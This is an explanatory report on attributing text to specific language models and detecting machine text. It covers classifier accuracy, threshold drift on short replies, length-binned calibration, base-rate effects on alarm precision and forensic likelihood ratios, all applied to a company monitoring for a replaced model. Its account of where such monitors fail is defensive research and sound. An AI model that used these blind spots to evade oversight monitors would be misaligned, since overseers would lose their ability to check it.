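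Żatuchin (2026), in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, found that a classifier could identify the source of an answer 97.8% of the time from its first 800 characters, or about 140 words. Always naming the most common source would have been right 31.5% of the time. The classifier counted sequences of two to four characters. The study used 5,028 answers to questions about gifts, companies and products, from GPT-5.2, Grok, Perplexity's sonar-pro, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without web search. Żatuchin kept only the first 800 characters of each answer because an output limit had cut off 83% of Gemini's answers in the largest group of questions, and a classifier could have recognised Gemini by its unfinished sentences.

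Accuracy was still 97.7% with brand names and other capitalised words hidden, so brand names contributed almost nothing. Layout contributed a great deal, and a classifier using only 24 statistics, such as the share of list items, the rate of digits and the average sentence length, reached 95.8%. A 40-word reply in plain prose lacks the evidence from headings and lists. But in Sun and colleagues' experiment, a classifier still identified the four instruct models 91.4% of the time when the prompt forbade formatting.

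Żatuchin's results were much less stable under new conditions. On five small groups of questions about Valentine's gifts that the classifier had not seen in training, accuracy was between 60% and 77% with three possible AI systems. Another group was collected differently, with web search switched on and prompts that often asked for sources. In this group, the classifier recognised all 120 of Perplexity's answers and none of Grok's 120. The new set-up may have caused the failure on Grok, but the version of Grok may also have changed. Żatuchin founded a company that sells measurements of how AI systems present brands, but reports these failures and withdraws several of the paper's earlier claims.

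Model updates cause similar trouble. In *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026), the best version of a classifier identified the source of 82.8% of texts when the source models' versions had changed since the classifier was trained, and 72.1% in a harder test that combined the version change with another shift. A monitor trained to recognise a replacement model from old examples may miss a newer version of it.

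### Why models are often easier to tell apart than people

The model of candidate scores allows a rough comparison of how easily language models and people can be identified. Sun and colleagues reached 93.0% accuracy with four candidates and replies of at most 100 words, which implies that the right model's score was on average 2.7 standard deviations above the others. For Luyckx and Daelemans' students, 140 words gave a gap of 1.07 standard deviations. Under the square-root law, the students would have had to write about 900 words to be as easy to identify as the language models.

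Part of this gap comes from how the experiments were set up. Each student supplied about 1,260 words of reference text, while a researcher can collect thousands of replies from a model. The classifiers used on the models were also much newer.

Models seem to be more consistent than people, whose habits change with mood and over the years. The same weights produce every reply, so a model's habits stay the same unless the developer changes the model or someone changes the prompt. Sun and colleagues measured how many words two replies to the same prompt have in common, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.66 when both replies came from one model and 0.50 when they came from different models. Studies of models also tend to have few candidates, often between two and eight, and many models repeat conspicuous layout habits from reply to reply.

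These advantages shrink when the candidates are closely related models or the prompt dictates the wording. They can even reverse when a classifier has seen more writing by the people than by the models. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, without a list of candidates. The reviewers' research interests probably helped, as topic often does with human authors. But the same model identified the exact version behind only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Its training data probably contained a good deal of the reviewers' other writing, but little or nothing by models that new.

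## What happens when a threshold set on long texts is applied to short ones?

A company that has tuned its monitor on long replies might keep the same threshold for short ones. Researchers have tested this on detectors of machine-written text and found that, depending on the detector, the false-positive rate can rise many times over, or it can fall while the detector misses nearly all the machine text.

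### Why short human texts cross the threshold

Many detectors score a text by averaging over its tokens, and the standard deviation of that average grows as the text gets shorter. Short human texts therefore get extreme scores more often, and a larger share of them cross a threshold that few long human texts reach.

Janga and Zhan call this threshold drift. They derive its size from the same assumptions and symbols as their formula for the minimum length:

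1. At the original length n₀, the threshold lies z₁₋α standard deviations above the human mean, at μ₀ + z₁₋α·σ₀/√(ρn₀).
2. At a shorter length n, the human mean is still μ₀, but the standard deviation has grown to σ₀/√(ρn).
3. Measured in this larger standard deviation, the threshold is only z₁₋α·√(n/n₀) above the mean.
4. The false-positive rate at length n is therefore 1 − Φ(z₁₋α·√(n/n₀)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

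The ratio ρ cancels out, so dependence between tokens doesn't change the result. For a starting false-positive rate of 1%, z₁₋α is 2.326. At half the original length, the threshold is 2.326 × √0.5 = 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and 5.0% of human texts exceed it. At a quarter of the length, it is 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, and 12.2% exceed it. The table applies the formula to two other starting rates.

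| Text length, compared with the length used to set the threshold | Set for 5% | Set for 1% | Set for 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 5% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Half | 12.2% | 5.0% | 0.43% |
| A quarter | 20.5% | 12.2% | 3.1% |
| A twentieth | 36% | 30% | 20% |

The stricter the threshold, the larger the factor by which false alarms increase on shorter texts. Suppose a company uses 200-token replies to set its monitor's threshold for one false alarm in 10,000, then applies that threshold to 10,000 replies a day of about 50 tokens (40 words) each. The formula predicts about 300 false alarms a day instead of one. The exact number is uncertain because real scores may not follow a normal distribution so far from the mean.

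In Janga and Zhan's simulation, a detector with a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate at 200 tokens caught about 60% of machine texts at that length and 52.5% at 10 tokens. But at 10 tokens it also flagged 29.5% of human texts. A developer who checks only the detection rate could easily overlook this increase in false positives.

### Two detectors, opposite errors

Janga and Zhan then tested three real detectors that need no training examples. The log-likelihood detector averages the log-probabilities that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, assigns to a text's tokens. The log-rank detector uses each token's position in GPT-2's ranking of possible next tokens. Binoculars compares the predictions of two versions of Falcon-7B, which is also an old model.

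The human texts came from Wikipedia, news articles and Amazon reviews. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B wrote passages on the same topics, and the researchers cut every text to its first 10, 20, 30, 50, 100 or 200 tokens. They set every threshold in the table to target a 5% false-positive rate. The middle columns show the false-positive rate at each length with a single threshold set on 200-token texts, and the last two show how much machine text each detector caught with a separate threshold for each length.

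| Tokens | False positives, log-likelihood | False positives, Binoculars | Machine texts caught, log-likelihood | Machine texts caught, Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 29.4% | 3.7% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 24.0% | 5.1% | 13.0% |
| 30 | 2.0% | 21.9% | 9.7% | 15.7% |
| 50 | 3.5% | 16.7% | 9.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 3.4% | 19.1% | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 5.8% | 6.8% | 36.3% | 59.1% |

The single threshold was too lenient for Binoculars on short texts and too strict for log-likelihood. Log-rank behaved much like log-likelihood.

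The difference comes from how the average score of human text changes with length. For Binoculars, the average was 0.899 at every length, so only the spread changed, as the formula assumes. For log-likelihood, the hard-to-predict first tokens lowered the average from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10. Higher log-likelihood counts as more machine-like, so short human texts moved away from the threshold.

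At 200 tokens, the fitted standard deviation of the human scores was 0.42, which puts the threshold at −3.46 + 1.645 × 0.42 = −2.77. At 10 tokens, the standard deviation was 1.37, but the human average had fallen so far that the threshold was still almost two standard deviations above it. The fitted average for machine texts had also fallen, to −5.35. If their scores are normally distributed, the old threshold would detect only about 1% of machine texts.

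Binoculars probably avoids this shift because it divides a text's improbability under one model by a baseline computed from that model's and a second model's predictions at the same positions. Early tokens that are hard to predict raise both numbers, so the ratio changes little. A company can tell which way its own monitor would err by comparing the average scores of the original model's short and long replies.

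The row for 200 tokens is not fully comparable with the others because only 102 of the news articles were long enough. News made up 2.5% of the texts at that length, compared with a third at the others. This may be why the false-positive rate for Binoculars does not fall steadily between 50 and 200 tokens. The imbalance also raised the share of machine texts caught at 200 tokens to 59%, from the roughly 54% that the same threshold would have caught with equal shares of the three sources. It caught 85% of the passages based on reviews, 42% of those based on news and 34% of those based on Wikipedia.

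In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) got a different result for Binoculars. They set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate on human documents of their original length, then applied them to texts cut to 200, 100 and 50 words. Binoculars remained stable at every length. Fast-DetectGPT, which compares a text's probability with that of alternatives a model might have produced, kept its false-positive rate at 1%, but the share of machine texts it caught fell from 72% to 32% at 50 words. RADAR, a trained detector, became far more likely to flag any text. The share of machine texts it caught rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts.

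One possible reason Binoculars is stable is that human texts also differ from each other in ways that don't average out over more tokens. If these differences already make the scores of long documents vary widely, the extra variation in short ones moves fewer texts across the threshold. Janga and Zhan's data are consistent with this. The standard deviation of log-likelihood scores for human text grew by a factor of 3.3 between 200 and 10 tokens, while the formula implies 4.5. The formula therefore shows how scores can drift, but a developer still has to measure how much they do.

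### A separate threshold for each length

Janga and Zhan correct for drift with length-binned conformal calibration, which sets thresholds by counting instead of by assuming a normal distribution. It works as follows:

1. Collect texts of known human origin and sort them into bins by length.
2. Run the detector on all of them and store the scores.
3. Score the new text and count how many calibration texts in its bin score at least as high.
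4. Add one to this count and divide by the number of calibration texts in the bin plus one. The result is the text's p-value.
5. Flag the text if its p-value is no higher than the intended false-positive rate.

With 999 calibration texts and an intended rate of 1%, the detector flags a new text if at most nine of them score at least as high, because (9 + 1) / 1,000 is 1%. If the new text is human and comes from the same mix of sources as the calibration texts, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top ten, whatever the shape of the score distribution. A monitor uses stored replies from the original model instead of human texts.

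In the experiment, this kept the false-positive rate close to the intended 5%. Over 300 random splits of the documents into calibration and test sets, the average rate was between 4.93% and 5.02% for every detector at every length.

Each threshold has to cover only a narrow range of text lengths. When Janga and Zhan used one threshold for all lengths from 10 to 100 tokens, Binoculars wrongly flagged 10.6% of human texts as machine-written at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100. With log-likelihood, the rate rose from 2.1% at 10 tokens to 8.3% at 100.

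Each bin also needs at least 99 calibration texts for a 1% rate, because with fewer, even a score above all of them gives a p-value of more than 1%. For a 0.01% rate, it needs at least 9,999.

These minimums are too small for a dependable threshold. The guarantee holds on average across calibration sets, but any one set may contain unusually high or low scores by chance. In simulations with an intended rate of 1%, the actual rate was between 0.02% and 3.7% in 95% of draws of 100 texts. The range narrowed to 0.5% to 1.8% with 1,000 texts, and to 0.6% to 1.4% with 2,000.

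A company with 100,000 stored replies could set a threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, but only the ten highest scores would determine it. If the replies are independent and all fall into one length bin, the actual rate would probably be between 0.005% and 0.017%. At 10,000 replies a day, that is roughly one false alarm every two days to nearly two a day. If the company divides the replies equally among five length bins, the range for each bin widens to between 0.001% and 0.03%.

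### When to give no verdict

Calibration restores the false-positive rate but doesn't add evidence. At 10 tokens, Binoculars catches 10.5% of machine texts at an intended false-positive rate of 5%, so it flags machine texts only about twice as often as human ones. Janga and Zhan therefore add an abstention rule. For each length bin, they calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of machine texts the detector catches at the calibrated threshold. If the upper end of the interval is below a chosen floor, the detector returns "insufficient evidence at this length" for every text in that bin.

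The rule uses only the length of the new text, not its score, so the false-positive guarantee still holds for the texts that receive a verdict.

With a floor of 80%, all three detectors abstained at every length. With a floor of 50%, only Binoculars gave verdicts, and only at 200 tokens. With a floor of 30%, all three gave verdicts, but only at 200 tokens. A 40-word reply would get no verdict under any of these floors.

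The rule is lenient when the developer has few machine texts to test on. If a detector caught two out of ten, the upper end of the interval would be about 56%, so the detector would pass a floor of 50%. Using the lower end instead would prevent this but would lead to more abstentions.

An average can also hide poor detection of one model's texts. At 200 tokens, log-likelihood detected 61% of Llama's texts but only 11.5% of Mistral's, and the combined figure of 36% still passed the 30% floor. A company cannot test its monitor on a replacement model it doesn't know, so it would have to test on several plausible substitutes and apply the floor to each.

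### One guarantee, several kinds of text

The guarantee applies to the mix of calibration texts as a whole, not to each kind of text. With the log-likelihood threshold for 50 tokens, the false-positive rate was 13.2% on Wikipedia and 0.8% on news. The average over all three sources was 4.9%, so the rate on Amazon reviews must also have been below 1%. The Wikipedia rate may be higher because encyclopedia articles open in formulaic ways, which makes their words easier to predict.

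The guarantee does not cover writers or subjects missing from the calibration set, deliberate edits, or texts that a person and a model wrote together. Janga and Zhan note that a group such as non-native writers needs its own calibration and testing.

The same problem arises in customer-service monitoring whenever the mix of replies changes. Suppose a monitor has a false-positive rate of 13% on replies about refunds and 1% on all others. If refunds make up a third of the replies, the overall rate is 5%. If a delivery failure raises their share to two thirds, the overall rate rises to 9%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed. Setting a separate threshold for each subject would help, but each threshold would then be calibrated on fewer replies.

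### Trained detectors on short passages

Trained detectors learn from examples of human and machine writing, and the best of them do much better on short texts than Binoculars. Their performance depends partly on the length of their training texts. *DetectRL* (2024) trained detectors on texts of 160 to 180 words. Their performance rose quickly as the test texts approached that length, then declined slightly as the texts got longer. Detectors that used only a language model's probabilities kept improving with length.

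In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (August 2025), Gehring and Paaßen tested four detectors on student essays of about 300 words and on versions shortened to at most 250, 200, 150, 100 and 50 words, cutting only at the ends of sentences. All four got worse as the texts got shorter, both in AUC and in the share of texts they caught at a 5% false-positive rate. Ghostbuster, which combines token probabilities with hand-picked features, declined the most. A classifier based on the language model RoBERTa declined the least and did best below 50 words, though its performance there was still very limited.

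Even at full length, the detectors caught only 22% to 55% of the unacceptable essays. The task was difficult because Gehring and Paaßen classed human essays as acceptable even when a language model had corrected or rewritten them. The study is therefore good evidence that shorter texts make detection harder, but weaker evidence of how well detectors separate purely human from purely machine text at 50 words.

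Total counts of characters, words and punctuation marks are a poor choice of features for texts of varying length, because they are low in any short text, whoever wrote it. The detectors in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) use up to 30 features, including these counts. They reached an F1 of 0.97 on one benchmark, but Pudasaini and colleagues found that the features that helped most within a benchmark were also the most sensitive to changes in text length, formatting and kind of text. Versions trained for a second benchmark, whose texts were on average less than half as long, reached an F1 of 0.80 at best. Length may be only part of the reason, because the second benchmark also covered more kinds of text and more models.

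The best independent results on very short passages come from Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on 1,992 human passages written before 2020, and on matching passages by GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. About 8% of the passages had fewer than 50 words. Originality.ai, one of the commercial detectors, rejected some of these as too short, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of the comparison on short passages.

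The table combines their results for passages under 50 words. The published rates imply about 164 human passages and the same number from each model. The averages weight every passage equally.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Machine passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 9.5% |

The open-source detector, an older classifier trained on GPT-2's output, flagged between 29% and 49% of the human passages, depending on the genre.

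Pangram's result is far better than Binoculars' 21.6% at 50 tokens. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, Pangram separated the two classes by about 4.4 standard deviations and Binoculars by 0.9. Under the square-root law, Binoculars would need roughly 25 times as much text to match Pangram. The comparison is rough because the texts differed, but it shows that weak detection at 50 tokens is partly a limitation of the older detectors.

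The detectors will probably do somewhat worse in use, for two reasons. Jabarian and Imas chose their thresholds using the same texts they tested the detectors on, and they had few short passages. Pangram flagged only about two human passages per comparison, so its actual false-positive rate could be about 4%. The news category had only nine short passages per model, so Pangram's 22% miss rate on news by Claude Opus 4 is two texts.

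Pangram gave each text a score between 0 and 1. The threshold that best separated human from machine text was 1.0 for excerpts from novels, which averaged almost 1,000 words, and 0.008 for Amazon reviews, which averaged about 80 words. Genre may explain part of this difference, but a threshold chosen on novels would have been wrong for reviews.

More recent detectors do well on longer passages, though less well when a model imitates a particular author's style. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the detectors available in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages and missed at most 1% of the machine texts written from simple prompts. They missed 10% and 11% of the texts in which models imitated an author.

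The company could not use any of these detectors directly as its customer-service monitor, because even a perfect one would label replies from both the original model and its replacement as machine-written. The company would have to train a similar classifier on replies from the original model and likely substitutes.

### Minimum lengths

Detector companies usually state a minimum text length, but they set it more by deciding which risks to accept than by measuring a limit. Pangram (2025) required at least 50 words in May 2025 and used the word "delve" to explain why. In its data, "delve" was nearly 15 times as common in machine writing as in human writing, but people also use the word, so the detector needs context.

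*Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) raised the minimum to 75 words in January 2026. A month later, *Introducing Pangram 3.2* (Thai, 2026) announced a return to 50 words and a 17% improvement in the rate of missed machine texts among short social media posts, at the same false-positive rate. Version 3.3 kept the 50-word minimum in May. The Decoder reported that Pangram claims one mistake per 24,000 documents for version 4, which it has since released. This overall rate doesn't show how often the detector is wrong on 50-word texts.

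Originality.ai requires at least 100 words for a scan on its website but sets no minimum for the same kind of scan when a program connects to the service directly, according to its help page *Minimum Word Counts For Scans*, updated in May 2026. The company warns that accuracy is lower below 100 words.

A word count also does not show what kind of text is being classified. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) recommends the detector for long-form writing in complete sentences and warns that templated or automated writing is more likely to cause false positives. Many customer-service replies contain templated sentences.

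Stock phrases also reduce the evidence in a text. In *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) give the example "Thank you for your letter", which a person and a model are about equally likely to write. They derive a lower bound on the number of sentences that even the best possible detector needs to reach a given AUC. If sentences are independent, the bound is proportional to 1/(1 − s)², where s is the share of sentences that are indistinguishable from human writing.

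For a monitor, the corresponding stock sentences are those that both the original model and its replacement would write. The reply to Maria has four sentences. If only its opening thanks is a stock sentence, s is 0.25 and the bound is 1.8 times as high as it would be without stock sentences. If the closing offer of help is also a stock sentence, s is 0.5 and the bound is four times as high as it would be without them.

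## What does an alarm mean when the behaviour is rare?

Calibrating the monitor at each length controls how often it flags replies from the original model. How much the company should trust an alarm also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of replies that come from a changed model.

### Prior odds times evidence

Bayes' rule makes the connection:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

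The prior odds are the odds that a reply comes from a changed model before anyone considers its style, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio for an alarm is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, since these are the chances of an alarm when the model has changed and when it hasn't.

The rates that Janga and Zhan measured for Binoculars can stand in for those of a monitor. At 50 tokens, it flagged 21.6% of machine texts and 4.9% of human ones. Suppose one reply in 1,000 comes from a changed model:

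1. The prior odds are 1 to 999.
2. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 21.6 / 4.9 = 4.4.
3. The posterior odds are 4.4 to 999, so the probability that the alarm is true is 4.4 / 1,003.4, or 0.4%.

The monitor's precision is the probability that a flagged reply comes from the changed model. Among 10,000 replies, ten come from the changed model, and the monitor flags about two of those ten and 488 of the rest.

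At 200 tokens, the true-positive rate was 59.1% and the false-positive rate was 6.8%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8.7 and a precision of 0.9%. The false-positive rate was somewhat high by chance. It averaged 4.95% over 300 random splits of the data, which would still give a precision of only 1.2%.

The table shows the precision at other base rates. Its last column uses Pangram's rates on passages under 50 words (98.3% true positives and 1.2% false positives).

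| Base rate | Binoculars, 50 tokens | Binoculars, 200 tokens | Pangram, under 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 82% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.3% | 8.0% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.09% | 0.8% |

A reply that raises no alarm almost certainly comes from the original model, but mainly because nearly all replies do. At 50 tokens and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the absence of an alarm only lowers the probability that the reply came from a changed model from 0.1% to 0.08%.

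### Balanced tests hide the false alarms

In many benchmarks, half of the texts have the property the classifier is looking for, so the prior odds are 1 and even Binoculars at 50 tokens looks reasonably accurate. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI-generated essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Its precision, the share of flagged essays that are AI-generated, is 95% if half of all the essays are AI-generated but 16% if 1% are.

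A balanced test can also lead to choosing the wrong classifier. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. An ensemble of several detectors looked better on the benchmark than the detector AIDE-ProGAN, but its false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high. If 1% of images are AI-generated, 57% of AIDE-ProGAN's alarms are correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's. These figures imply that the ensemble caught only about 6% more of the AI-generated images.

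*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, reports precision at a base rate of 8%. That is roughly the share of user queries in real deployments that are malicious, and the benchmark's developers acknowledge that it is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. They call a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of cases and has a precision of at least 70%. By Bayes' rule, a monitor that just meets both conditions has a false-positive rate of 2.8%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, its precision would be 2.6%.

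At that base rate, an alarm is as likely to be true as false when its likelihood ratio is 999. A monitor that catches 80% of the changed model's replies would therefore need a false-positive rate of 0.08%. For nine in ten alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%.

The precision a monitor needs depends on how much harm a false alarm does. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) calculates the break-even precision for a monitor that makes a model reconsider a step in its reasoning. In one case, the model would gain accuracy overall even if fewer than 30% of the flags were right. Llama 3.1 8B needed at least 56% to be right because it more often abandoned correct reasoning when told to reconsider. Similarly, a company that can settle an alarm by checking a server log can tolerate more false alarms than one that takes its agent offline each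 time.

### What a stricter threshold costs in text

If the false-positive rate stays at 5%, the likelihood ratio of an alarm cannot exceed 20, because the true-positive rate cannot exceed 100%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision stays below 2% however long the text is. Longer texts help far more if the company uses them to set a stricter threshold.

Janga and Zhan's formula for the minimum length shows how much more text a lower false-positive rate requires. If both classes have the same spread, the required length is proportional to (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)². The table extends the earlier example to other false-positive rates, keeping the true-positive rate at 80%.

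| False-positive rate | (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² | Minimum length in tokens | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.2 | 184 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 10.0 | 298 | 80 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 15.5 | 459 | 800 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 20.8 | 618 | 8,000 | 89% |

Cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of 500 requires only about 3.4 times as much text, because the tail of a normal distribution thins out so quickly that the threshold has to move just from 1.6 to 3.7 standard deviations above the mean.

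A company that can't get longer texts gains much less from a stricter threshold. Under the same normal model, Binoculars would catch about 0.2% of 50-token machine texts at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The likelihood ratio of an alarm would rise from 4.4 to about 22, but if 1 in 1,000 texts were machine-written, precision would still be only 2%.

### Errors that more text does not remove

A strict threshold needs little extra text if the scores are normally distributed, but that assumption is least reliable in the tail. Two distributions can agree closely at 5% and differ greatly at 0.01%. For example, Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom is bell-shaped, with heavy tails, though not quite as heavy as the heaviest that Janga and Zhan measured for human texts with Binoculars. If a developer assumes a normal distribution but the scores follow this one, with the same mean and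 standard deviation, a threshold meant for a false-positive rate of 5% gives 4.5%, which is close to the target. A threshold meant for 0.01% gives 0.19%, and the precision falls from the 89% in the table to 29%.

Heavy tails can arise when a classifier misjudges certain texts at any length. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), three of 11 famous texts, including the US Constitution, scored as machine-written. The Constitution appears so often in training data that language models predict its wording easily, however long the extract is. Customer-service replies that quote a fixed legal notice could cause a similar problem. If 1 in 1,000 of the original model's replies always triggers the alarm, the false-positive rate cannot fall below 0.1%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision then cannot exceed about 50%.

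*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found evidence of this kind of error on the web. It set detection thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate on benchmark texts, then tested them on web pages from before the GPT-3.5 models, when it assumes there was almost no AI text. The false-positive rates were higher than 1%, and the errors clustered by site, which suggests that site templates triggered the detector. *NormDetect* (2026) therefore requires a strict rate to hold in every section of a site. It also reports that a trained component could rank the tail of human texts worse than a single untrained score did, so training does not guarantee better results at strict thresholds.

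The company can only verify a false-alarm rate of 0.01% by counting false alarms on clean replies that it did not use to set the threshold. If the true rate were 0.01%, the chance of no false alarm in n independent replies would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 replies. So 30,000 clean replies without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%. If there were one false alarm, the company would need about 47,000 replies for the same confidence. Measuring the rate to within a fifth of its value would take about 100 false alarms, and therefore about a million replies.

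A service that sends 10,000 replies a day collects 30,000 in three days, but those replies may all reflect the same promotion or delivery failure. If so, they are weaker evidence about the rest of the year than 30,000 independent replies would be.

### The same problem in intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem decades ago. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small network that logs a million records a day. Two attempted break-ins a day leave traces in ten records each, so 1 record in 50,000 shows signs of an intrusion. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are true if the detector catches every one of these records, and 58% if it catches 70% of them. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, at most 2% of alarms are true.

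The detection rate made little difference in this example, and Axelsson concluded that the main limit on such systems is how well they suppress false alarms. The argument also depends on how people react to false alarms. Axelsson had no experiments from computer security, but studies of industrial control rooms suggested that most operators stop trusting a system well before half of its alarms are false.

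Axelsson then compared these requirements with test results from the 1990s. The best detectors that looked for known attack patterns nearly met them, although their detection rates fell sharply on new attacks. Anomaly detectors, which learn what is normal and flag departures from it, had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. A style monitor without examples of the replacement model's writing is also an anomaly detector.

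However, the example treats each event separately. Axelsson conceded that it may not suit the detection of stolen accounts, because an intruder using someone else's account can leave traces in many more records. Similarly, a replacement model may write thousands of replies, and a monitor could pool the evidence from them.

### How forensic experts report the evidence

A forensic expert doesn't know the prior odds that a suspect wrote a text, because those odds depend on the rest of the case. The expert therefore reports a likelihood ratio and leaves the posterior odds to the court. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues, 2026) lists the Royal Statistical Society and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes among the bodies that support this practice.

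In *Strength of linguistic text evidence*, Ishihara (2017) measured how these ratios change with text length, using chat messages by 115 sex offenders. The system combined measures of style with sequences of words and characters. It compared 39 pairs of texts by the same author and 1,482 pairs by different authors.

Ishihara judged the ratios by their log-likelihood-ratio cost, which penalises a ratio more the more strongly it supports the wrong answer. For two texts by the same author, the penalty is 0.14 for a ratio of 10, 1 for a ratio of 1 and 3.5 for a ratio of 1/10. The system's cost is the mean of the average penalty for same-author pairs and the average penalty for different-author pairs. A system that always gives a ratio of 1 provides no information and has a cost of 1.

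| Tokens in each text | Equal error rate | Log-likelihood-ratio cost |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.42 |
| 1,500 | 5% | 0.15 |
| 2,500 | 2% | 0.20 |

The system told authors apart best at 2,500 tokens, but its cost was higher than at 1,500 (0.20 compared with 0.15) because it gave a few pairs of texts by different authors strong ratios in favour of a single author. With so few same-author pairs, this difference in cost may not mean much.

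Some ratios were implausibly large, including one greater than 10²² from the best version of the system, which used up to 2,500 tokens. Ishihara attributed such values to extrapolation, since a small database contains few examples in the tails. A method that limits ratios to what the data can support reduced the maximum to about 28. With even prior odds, a ratio of 28 gives a probability of 97%, but with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 it gives 2.7%. The limit shows that a company needs many test cases before it can justify a ratio near 1,000. It would probably rise with more data, so it does not measure how much evidence 2,500 tokens contain.

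Raw scores can also exaggerate the evidence in long texts. In *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) examined a method that adds up a log likelihood ratio for each token. They interpret a score of 4 as odds of 10,000 to 1, but many scores were between 50 and 100. They suspect the method counts each repetition of a habit as new evidence. Multiplying the score by the share of tokens that occur only once in the text gave much more realistic ratios, and did at least as well as a trained calibration model in about 45% of tests.

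That correction has its own problem with short texts, in which most words occur only once. On text messages, Barlow and colleagues obtained good results with at least 200 tokens each of questioned and reference text. With 100 tokens of reference text, all three methods had costs above 0.9 and so gave almost no information. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* states that tests must reflect the conditions of the case and use relevant data, so ratios measured on chat messages cannot be applied to customer-service replies.

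A monitor could report likelihood ratios too. An alarm is the same whether a reply scores just above the threshold or far above it. Under the normal model for Binoculars at 50 tokens, the likelihood ratio is about 3 for a score at the threshold and about 17 for a score 3.7 standard deviations from the human mean. Unlike a forensic expert, the company can estimate the prior odds, for example from its records of past model changes.

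### Estimating how common the behaviour is

The company may only want to know what share of its replies come from a changed model. It can then correct the share of flagged replies for the expected errors, even if it can't tell which alarms are true. Rogan and Gladen published the standard formula in 1978:

estimated share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

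*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applies this correction to a scanner that looks for security vulnerabilities in "skills", add-ons for AI agents. The scanner flagged 26.1% of the skills. In a check of 200 skills, it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the safe ones. The corrected share of vulnerable skills is (0.261 − 0.058) / (0.825 − 0.058), or 26.5%. But the 5.8% comes from only eight errors among 137 safe skills. The true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 11%, which would put the corrected share from 29% down to 21%.

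The formula's sampling error follows from the variance V of each of its three inputs. If π is the true share, then

V(estimate) ≈ [V(flagged share) + (1 − π)² · V(false-positive rate) + π² · V(true-positive rate)] / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)²

When π is small, this variance includes almost all of the uncertainty about the false-positive rate and almost none of the uncertainty about the true-positive rate. For Binoculars at 50 tokens, the two rates differ by only 0.167, so dividing by that difference multiplies any error in the numerator by about six.

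Suppose the company applies such a monitor to 10,000 replies, 10% of which come from a changed model. The monitor flags about 6.5% of the replies, and the company estimates the changed model's share at 10%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the true share is 0.1%, the monitor flags 4.90% of the replies, compared with 4.88% if none came from a changed model. The margin is then 2.5 points, 25 times the share the company wants to measure. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 6.4 million replies, even if the company knew both error rates exactly.

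Janga and Zhan's 95% confidence interval for this false-positive rate runs from 3.9% to 6.1%. That uncertainty alone can shift the estimate by six or seven points, and reading more replies from the live service does not reduce it.

The formula also gives a negative estimate, which is impossible, whenever the flagged share is below the false-positive rate (*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability*, 2024). *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero, which is sensible for a single estimate but biases an average upward. In the example above, a company that did this for many batches of 10,000 replies would get an average estimate of about 0.5% even if the model had never changed.

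If a monitor raises no alarms, no correction can recover how common the behaviour is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that judged the work of deployed agents. It caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure and flagged nothing in one batch.

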